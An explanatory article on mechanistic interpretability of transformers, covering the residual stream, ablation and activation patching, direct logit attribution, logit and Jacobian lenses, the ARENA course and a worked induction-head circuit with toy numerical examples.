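# Mechanistic interpretability in practice: the residual stream, induction heads, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

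## What a transformer does and how people learn to take one apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its outputs, step by step. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. Unlike source code, though, the procedures inside a language model were not written by anyone. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but it doesn't show the people running it what those numbers do.

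Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To produce a chatbot's reply, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one of these pieces and appends it to the text.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the models Nanda describes, that vocabulary normally has about 50,000 entries. We assume here that the tokens are "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", "is" and "in", but real splits are often messier. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

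A lookup table called the embedding then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer adds to it.

The layers alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every position, a head computes weights for only that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head brings in information from those positions in those proportions. MLP layers transform information within a single position. An MLP layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers from the position's vector, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the vector. One such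 function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

A made-up network with only four numbers per position illustrates what the two kinds of layer do. The first number is 1 if the previous token is "Eiffel", the second is 1 if the current token is "Tower", the third stands for "located in Paris", and the fourth stands for "located in Rome".

1. An early attention head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The vector at "Tower" is now (1, 1, 0, 0).
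2. One unit in an MLP layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. At "Tower" this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The layer multiplies the result by 4 and adds it to the third number, so the vector becomes (1, 1, 4, 0). After "water" in place of "Eiffel" the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the layer would add nothing.
3. A later attention head, working at "in", puts a weight of 0.9 on "Tower" and copies over the two location numbers. The third number at "in" becomes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.
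4. The unembedding, a last linear map, turns the vector at "in" into a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a score that can be any number. Say that "Paris" gets 3.6, while "London" and "Rome" get 1.6 and 0.6 from a general tendency to name big cities after "in".

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With only these three candidates, the powers are 36.6, 5.0 and 1.8, and the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Nanda uses the same prompt to illustrate what a head like the one in step 3 might do. In his example, too, earlier layers have already looked up the tower's location, and the head only moves it.

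Real models differ in ways that matter later. They rescale the vector before each layer reads it, they need some way to mark word order, and they compute a prediction at every position, not only the last. This third difference confused several of the thirteen philosophy graduate students in Lincroft and colleagues' introductory workshop on these methods.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, such as the "subtract 1" and "multiply by 4" in step 2 of the example, and they are the same for every prompt. (An attention head also gives weights to positions, but it computes those anew each time.) Activations are the values that a particular prompt produces. A neuron is one of the intermediate units of an MLP layer. A feature is a property of the input that researchers believe the model represents and uses, such as "this token ends the name of something in Paris". A circuit is a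 set of connected components that together carry out a describable computation, such as the first head, the neuron and the second head in the example. Nanda concedes that "feature" and "circuit" are fuzzy terms. In the example, each feature has its own number, but real models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

### Observing an activation and testing what it causes

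A researcher can record activations and look for patterns in them, which shows what information is present at some point in the network but not whether the network uses it. For example, suppose the toy model had a fifth number that was 1 wherever a token ended the name of a tourist attraction, and no later layer read it. A researcher could tell from this number, without error, whether the prompt mentions a tourist attraction, yet setting it to zero would not change any logit.

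Lincroft and colleagues give a real example of both kinds of evidence. They took the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 of a language model and passed it directly through the unembedding to see which tokens it was closest to. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the vector already contained some information about the location. They then copied the vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Only this second step shows that later layers use the information in the vector.

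Researchers have three main ways of intervening. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Steering adds to, or scales, a direction in the internal vector during a run in order to change behaviour. For the toy network, assume that a second neuron writes 4 into the "Rome" number at "Colosseum". The logits are then:

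| Run | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt, untouched | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Eiffel Tower prompt, "Eiffel Tower" neuron ablated | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Colosseum prompt, vector at "Colosseum" replaced by the one from "Tower" | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Colosseum prompt, 4 added to the "Paris" number at "Colosseum" | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
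| Colosseum prompt, 8 added to the "Paris" number at "Colosseum" | 7.2 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Ablation often replaces an activation with zero, but a neuron whose activation stays around 5 on all text is never zero in normal use, so zeroing it may disrupt later layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. Damage to the output also doesn't show why a component matters. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the component might track that the text is English, that the sentence states a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

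With patching, researchers can narrow this down by choosing the second prompt. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, and activations from an Italian version of the sentence test for the language. But patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that encodes "the answer will be a place" does the same thing for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so copying its activations across changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

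The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. These tests can give different results. The toy neuron, for example, fires only when both "Eiffel" and "Tower" are present. If the corrupted prompt contains neither word, restoring one of the two inputs has no effect, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Corrupting either input in the clean run destroys the answer, which shows that both matter. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, restoring one is enough, but knocking out one has no effect.

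Researchers have found such redundancy in real models. Some attention heads, called backup heads, contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

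One way to get a direction for steering is to subtract the vector at "Colosseum" from the vector at "Tower". Adding that full difference at "Colosseum" would just reproduce the patch, so people usually average the differences over many prompt pairs to keep what the pairs have in common. The experimenter can then choose any strength. In the table, adding 4 leaves "Rome" ahead and adding 8 puts "Paris" first, but 8 is twice the largest value the toy model produces by itself. Successful steering at that strength shows how later layers respond to an unusual vector, which may differ from how the model works on ordinary text.

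### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a widely used practical course in these methods. Callum McDougall founded it and later spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to Google DeepMind. Some of the early material came from MLAB, an older machine learning bootcamp for people interested in AI safety. The course now runs for four weeks in London, including one on transformers and interpretability, plus an optional week of fundamentals. ARENA reports that its eighth run, in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications and that 26 people completed it. The exercises are free online, so far more people can use them.

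Those exercises are code notebooks. McDougall typically replicates a published result, then splits his code into functions for the learner to write, with explanations and hints in between. Participants in the London programme work through them in pairs. ARENA asks applicants to code well in Python and to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and sends out about eight hours of preparatory work. Keeping track of the shapes of multi-dimensional arrays may be harder than the mathematics. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, reports getting stuck mostly on which axis holds the position in the text, which holds the vector, and what happens when a line of code rearranges them.

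Much interpretability material uses TransformerLens, Nanda's open-source Python library. It loads an open model, names each internal activation, and lets the user save or overwrite that activation during a run, which is all that ablation and patching require. The library was formerly called EasyTransformer, according to its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, and older code may still use that name.

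Participants in ARENA's eighth run rated their confidence in identifying circuits at 4.3 out of 10 beforehand and 7.9 afterwards, but these are self-ratings without a comparison group. Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled study of a much lighter form of hands-on learning. They gave 61 non-experts either PatchLens, a browser tool in which the user patches activations by dragging them from one run to another, or an established interactive guide to the transformer's architecture. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 people in the other group. Intervening on a model clearly gets people to ask their own questions, but the knowledge test afterwards was inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether it also teaches them more.

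ARENA's interpretability chapter had twelve sets of exercises in August 2026, by Kaieda's count. Four of them form the main sequence: "Transformers from Scratch" (1.1), "Intro to Mech Interp" (1.2), "Interpretability with SAEs" (1.3.3) and "SAE Circuits" (1.4.2), also called "Attribution Graphs". The last is recent. ARENA does not list attribution graphs among the topics for its January 2026 run, but it does for the run that began in May. The outline for the run planned for October 2026 includes steering vectors, linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", but neither sparse autoencoders nor attribution graphs.

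### Why the ideas come in this order

The residual stream is a shared vector that every layer adds to, and the other methods all read from it or write to it. Researchers therefore know where to look, but not what any particular layer contributes. Induction heads were an early case in which they could fully explain that contribution. These are a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, so if "Potter" followed the first "Harry", a second "Harry" raises the logit of "Potter". Anthropic's interpretability researchers published the general framework in December 2021 and the main paper on induction heads in March 2022, both in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

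Researchers found that circuit in small models with no MLP layers, where the heads move mostly tokens and positions, which are easy to name. MLP layers are harder to interpret because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units than neurons. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations using only a few of its many parts at a time, in the hope that each part, or latent, will correspond to one feature.

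Even a perfect set of latents at two points in a model would not explain how the earlier ones produce the later ones. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), tracing this is hard because a typical SAE latent combines many neurons, so following its influence through an MLP layer can mean tracking an infeasible number of them, each with its own non-linearity. The method in *Circuit Tracing* avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. It then builds an attribution graph, which shows how much each part contributes to the next on a single prompt.

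## The residual stream as a running sum

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their account of language models on the fact that layers only add to the running vector. Other researchers often called this vector an "embedding", but Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because "embedding" suggests a description of the current token, and they believed the vector often holds information about other tokens too.

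Write x(l) for the vector at one token position before layer l, and F(l) for what layer l adds there. If we count attention layers and MLP layers separately, the update is

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(l)

Starting from the embedding x(0) and applying this L times gives

x(L) = x(0) + F(0) + F(1) + … + F(L−1)

The final vector is the embedding plus the output of every layer. Each layer computes its output from the sum so far, and an attention layer also uses the sums at earlier positions, so later terms depend on earlier ones.

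Each layer's output can be split into smaller terms. Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplying that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into blocks, one per head, so that the layer's output becomes a sum of head outputs. An MLP layer's output is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector of output weights. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each and 12 MLP layers. Leaving constant terms aside, its final vector at any position is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

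Not every current model fits the equation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* notes that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes a matrix between layers instead of a single vector. The model also mixes the parts of that matrix as it passes through the layers.

### Reading, writing and virtual weights

Each layer first reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and finally writes to the stream by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product. Non-linear steps such as ReLU happen inside the layer, between the read and the write. If we ignore normalisation for now, only further additions change the stream between one layer's write and a later layer's read.

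Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can calculate how strongly any two layers are directly connected, however far apart they are. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 has output weights (1, 2, 0) and a neuron in layer 9 has input weights (3, −1, 4). When the first neuron's activation rises by 1, the input to the second rises by 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 4 = 1. Elhage and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. For whole layers, the virtual weights are the product of the later layer's input matrix and the earlier layer's output matrix. Researchers can compute them from the trained weights without running a prompt. However, virtual weights leave out indirect connections through other layers, and some are accidental by-products of representing many directions in fewer dimensions.

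If the second neuron's input weights were (2, −1, 4), the virtual weight would be 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the first neuron would not directly influence the second. Layers can therefore use different subspaces of the stream as separate channels. An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so two heads can easily use subspaces that don't overlap.

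The stream still has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 MLP layers, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and just as many neurons in later layers have yet to read from it. A layer's output also stays in the stream until another layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back roughly the negative of what they read.

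### Whether single coordinates mean anything

Each number in the Eiffel Tower example's vector had its own meaning, but nothing in a transformer's design requires this. If one neuron writes (1, 0) and another reads with weights (1, 0), the virtual weight is 1. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and the virtual weight is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would likewise change the coordinates but not the model's outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the stream, researchers should look for meaning in directions, since they have no reason to expect a single number, such as the 300th, to have a meaning of its own.

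In trained models, the axes of the residual stream matter more than this argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If features lay in random directions, the numbers in a vector should look normally distributed. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the same vectors at random, which shows that the extreme values depended on the original axes.

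To find the cause, they then tried a version of layer normalisation that treats all axes alike, but the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on its particular axes. When they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates the layers used internally. The most likely remaining cause was the training algorithm, Adam, though they did not prove it. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and rotating them back gives the same model as training without the rotation under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam.

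So the original claim is correct about what the architecture can compute, but it does not describe what training produces. However, a coordinate with a very large value is not necessarily meaningful, and methods that select the largest values can produce misleading results because of it.

### Direct logit attribution

The unembedding is a linear map as well, so it can act on each term of the sum separately. Let w be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to one token. Its logit is the dot product w · x(L), which equals

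w · x(0) + w · F(0) + … + w · F(L−1)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. Splitting a logit this way is called direct logit attribution. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often compare two tokens by replacing w with the difference between their rows.

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, one attention head and one MLP layer, and the difference between the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" is (0.2, 1, 0.5).

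| Component | Output | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 + 0 + 0 | 0.2 |
| Head | (0, 2, 0) | 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 |
| MLP layer | (0, −0.5, 1) | 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | (1, 1.5, 1) | 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.5 | 2.2 |

The logit of "Paris" is 2.2 higher than the logit of "Rome", which makes "Paris" about nine times as likely. Nearly all of the difference comes from the head. The embedding's contribution can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, because it contains no information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

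The MLP layer can still affect the logit difference even though its direct contribution is zero. Suppose it comes before the head, and the head attends to its own position, doubles the third number there and writes the result into the second place. The head then wrote 2 only because the MLP layer had put a 1 in the third place. If we ablate the MLP layer, the head writes 0 and the logit difference drops from 2.2 to 0.2. Direct logit attribution credits the full 2 to the head because it counts only each component's direct effect on the output.

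### What layer normalisation does to the sum

The calculation above leaves out layer normalisation, which most transformers apply before each layer reads the stream and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these operations except the division are linear, so researchers can merge them into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing one component changes how much every other component contributes.

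Researchers usually freeze the scale, which means they record the divisor from the actual run and treat it as a constant so that the contributions add up again. A component's true direct effect is the change in the output after subtracting the component from the final vector and normalising again. The next table compares the frozen-scale contribution with the true direct effect for the same three components. It uses RMSNorm, a common variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

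| Component | Contribution with frozen scale | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Head | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| MLP layer | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sum | 1.85 | 1.69 |

Only the frozen-scale column adds up to the actual logit difference, which is now 1.85, but the embedding has the wrong sign in that column. Removing the embedding takes away a little support for "Paris", but it also shortens the vector, so the normalisation scales up what is left and the difference grows.

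The error is substantial in real models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences and found an average gap of 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They also produced versions of GPT-2 without the problem by replacing the varying divisor with a fixed average in one place at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement. This extended Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). The gap was exactly zero in the resulting version of GPT-2 Small.

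The modified models performed only slightly worse on most text. On a filtered test set, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size. However, the largest version made extremely overconfident errors on a few unusual sequences. The modified models also differ internally from the originals, so an exact attribution in one of them is only indirect evidence about ordinary GPT-2.

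### Later layers compensate for what is missing

Direct logit attribution and ablation often disagree even when the normalisation error is small. The reason is self-repair, the general term for the kind of compensation that backup heads provide. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

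Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair when results were averaged over a million tokens, though it was usually incomplete. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens. For a single head, it could be nearly absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of every effect gets repaired, therefore doesn't fit these data.

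Part of the compensation comes from normalisation rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and normalisation then magnifies everything else, as with the embedding in the table. If the correct token's logit is 15 and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, normalisation adds about 0.3 to the logit, enough to account for all the self-repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may explain about 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

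Another mechanism is erasure, in which MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier components wrote. In the three-part example, suppose the MLP layer comes after the head and contributes its −0.5 in response to the head's 2. Ablating the head removes the 2, but the MLP layer also stops subtracting 0.5, so the logit difference falls by only 1.5, from 2.2 to 0.7 (again ignoring normalisation). Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons did most of the erasing on any given prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts. This makes it hard to predict from the weights how much compensation an ablation will trigger.

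### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads the running sum before it is complete by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the result as what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. Lincroft and colleagues did much the same when they found "France" and "Paris" in the vector at "Tower".

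In the three-part example without normalisation, where the head comes before the MLP layer, the readings are 0.2 after the embedding, 2.2 after the head and 2.2 after the MLP layer. Direct logit attribution gives the change from each reading to the next. Elhage and colleagues considered these changes more fundamental, because the stream is only the sum of what many heads and neurons have written to it.

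The logit lens works best in late layers. An early layer may write information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding cannot. In the version where the MLP layer comes first and the head doubles the third number, the stream after the MLP layer is (1, −0.5, 1), and the logit lens gives 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. The stream already contains the number that will soon push "Paris" far ahead, but the lens doesn't show that later effect.

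### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when each number at layer l changes slightly. They computed it for many positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions, and averaged the results into one matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

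softmax(U · norm(J · x(l)))

where U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

In the example, the later head adds twice the third number to the second. J therefore turns (1, −0.5, 1) into (1, 1.5, 1), and the reading rises from 0.2 to the correct 2.2. If the head did this in only half of all contexts, the averaged matrix would add the third number only once, and the reading would be 1.2. J is averaged because the lens is meant to show which words a vector tends to make the model say, now or later, regardless of how the model uses that vector on one prompt.

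Gurnee and colleagues used the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, they measured the stream's components along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

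The "spider" direction might simply contain some "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and then the number.

The few lens directions active at any time accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the stream's vectors, and much of the model's work seems not to depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet 4.5 then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers compare this small, widely used set of representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, an interpretation that goes well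 beyond what the lens measures.

The method can also name only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The R-lens reduces that noise by computing the sensitivities differently, partly by treating the normalisation divisor as a constant. In one of its developers' examples, "Japan" shows up at the word "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. The smallest models they tested showed no benefit. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work, builds on the R-lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities to the average, so they group similar activations, compute a separate matrix for each group, and combine the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it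 revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) likewise adds effects that pass through later layers, but uses them to interpret single latents of a sparse autoencoder.

Attempts to reproduce the J-lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. That test fitted the J-lens on at most 150 sequences instead of 1,000. It also scored how well each lens recovered the tokens that came next, whereas the main case for the J-lens rests on concepts the model uses without saying them. The result is still a good reason to run the simpler logit lens as a comparison, especially on small models.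 A variant in the same test that kept only the largest entries of J seemed to win at 7 layers, but it was predicting commas and spaces, and most of what remained came from GPT-2's outlier coordinates.

As *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* puts it, the J-lens finds variables, but it reveals little about how the model computes them. Even a perfect lens would leave this large gap. Direct logit attribution has a similar limitation. If a head adds 2 in favour of "Paris", the attribution is 2 whether the head copied the word from an earlier sentence or moved a fact that an MLP layer retrieved at "Tower".

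## Attention heads and the discovery of the induction circuit

To tell whether a head copied "Paris" from an earlier sentence or moved a fact about the Eiffel Tower, a researcher needs to know which positions the head reads from and what it does with the information there. A head uses separate weights for each. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads while using this separation to analyze transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

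### Where a head reads and what it writes

Each attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the residual stream's vector at a position into a query, a key and a value. The fourth, W_O, turns the head's result back into a vector of the stream's size. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head's queries, keys and values have 64, so the first three matrices are 64 × 768 and W_O is 768 × 64.

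At position i, the head does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and divides each by 8, the square root of 64.
2. Softmax turns these scores into the attention weights A(i, j).
3. The head averages the values in these proportions, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at i.

If x_i is the stream's vector at position i, and T turns a column of numbers into a row, this amounts to

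score(i, j) = x_iᵀ · W_Qᵀ W_K · x_j / 8

output(i) = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V · x_j

W_Q and W_K appear only as a product, and so do W_O and W_V. The product W_QK is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. W_OV is its OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and what it writes. Both are 768 × 768, but everything passes through 64 numbers, so a head can use at most 64 independent directions of the stream at a time. Models run with the separate matrices because each product has six times as many entries as the two matrices it replaces. The products are easier to interpret, however, because they relate one stream vector directly to another.

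The only non-linear step is the softmax, which belongs to the QK side. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one that records every attention pattern and a second that reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head is linear. For example, if a head gives two positions weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and its OV circuit doubles a number, then inputs of 4 and 8 produce 2 × (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8) = 10. Raising the first input by 1 always adds 1.5 to the output. In an ordinary run, the same change might also shift the weights, so the output could change by a different amount.

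In a model without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens if researchers freeze the attention patterns. They can then multiply out the matrices and examine each path from an input token to the logits separately.

### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers only embeds a token and unembeds it. Its logits come from the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices, a table with one entry for every pair of current and next tokens, so it can learn only how often one token follows another.

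One attention layer adds two more tables for each head. Multiplying the QK circuit by the embedding on both sides gives a score for how strongly any token attends to any other. Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding and the unembedding shows how much attending to any token raises or lowers each logit. Together, the tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token, whose logit changes. In one of their examples, the source is "Israel", the current token is "K" and the next is "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

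In one one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. Some heads could also copy a word that was tokenised differently the second time. For example, a tokeniser may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

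The separation into two tables also causes the head to make errors. Suppose that a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from both "in" and "at", and that its OV circuit adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" for full attention to "keep". The head then adds 2 to both logits after "keep … in" and after "keep … at", although only "mind" fits the first and only "bay" fits the second. The attention depends on the source and the current token, and the effect on the logits depends on the source and the next token, so a single head cannot link "in" to "mind" and "at" to "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they looked through the tables, which shows that the tables can explain odd behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

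Each table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. The model contains no unexplained algorithm, but it has far too many numbers for anyone to keep in mind.

### How heads in different layers combine

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output to build its own queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition).

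V-composition chains two movements of information. If each of two heads attends to the previous token, together they move information two places forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit, each the product of the two heads' corresponding parts. Q- and K-composition instead change where the later head attends, so its attention can depend on more than the two tokens involved.

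"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measured how much V-composition mattered in one two-layer model by running the model four times. The first run recorded all the attention patterns, and the later runs reused them. The second run saved the heads' outputs but kept them out of the residual stream, so only the direct path reached the logits. The third run added those saved outputs to the stream, which included the effect of each head acting alone, and saved the heads' new outputs. The fourth run added the outputs saved during the third, which also included the effect of the virtual heads. This last step improved the predictions only slightly. Most of the benefit came from individual heads in the second layer, though the frozen patterns already included any effect of the first layer on where those heads attended.

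### The induction circuit, step by step

In the sequence 7, 42, 13, 7, 42, 13, each number stands for an arbitrary token. A start marker comes before the sequence, as in many models. At the second 7, the model should predict 42. To do this, a head needs to find the position after the earlier 7 and copy the token there. A head that found the earlier 7 and copied it would wrongly predict 7.

A stream of nine numbers is enough to build a circuit that does this. The first three numbers identify the current token: (1, 0, 0) for 7, (0, 1, 0) for 42 and (0, 0, 1) for 13. The next three will hold the previous token and the last three will hold the logits, and all six start at zero. For the start marker, all nine numbers are zero.

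1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies its first three numbers into the second group. At 42 the stream now records that the token before was 7.
2. An induction head in the second layer builds its query by doubling the first group, which gives (2, 0, 0) at the second 7. It builds its keys by doubling the second group. The key at 42 is also (2, 0, 0), so the score is 4. (We leave out the division by a square root.)
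3. Softmax gives 42 a weight of 54.6 / (54.6 + 4) = 0.93.
4. The OV circuit takes the first group at the attended position, multiplies it by 5 and adds it to the logits.

| Position | Token | Current-token group | Previous-token group | Score from the second 7 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 42 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.93 |
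| 3 | 13 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 7 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.02 |

The logit of 42 rises to 4.66, compared with 0.17 for 7 and 0.09 for 13, which gives 42 a probability of 98% among these three tokens. The head looked back two places here, but the same weights would make it look back 49 if the repeated block had 50 tokens. The head's attention to 42 did not depend on which token it was, so the circuit can continue pairs that never appeared in training.

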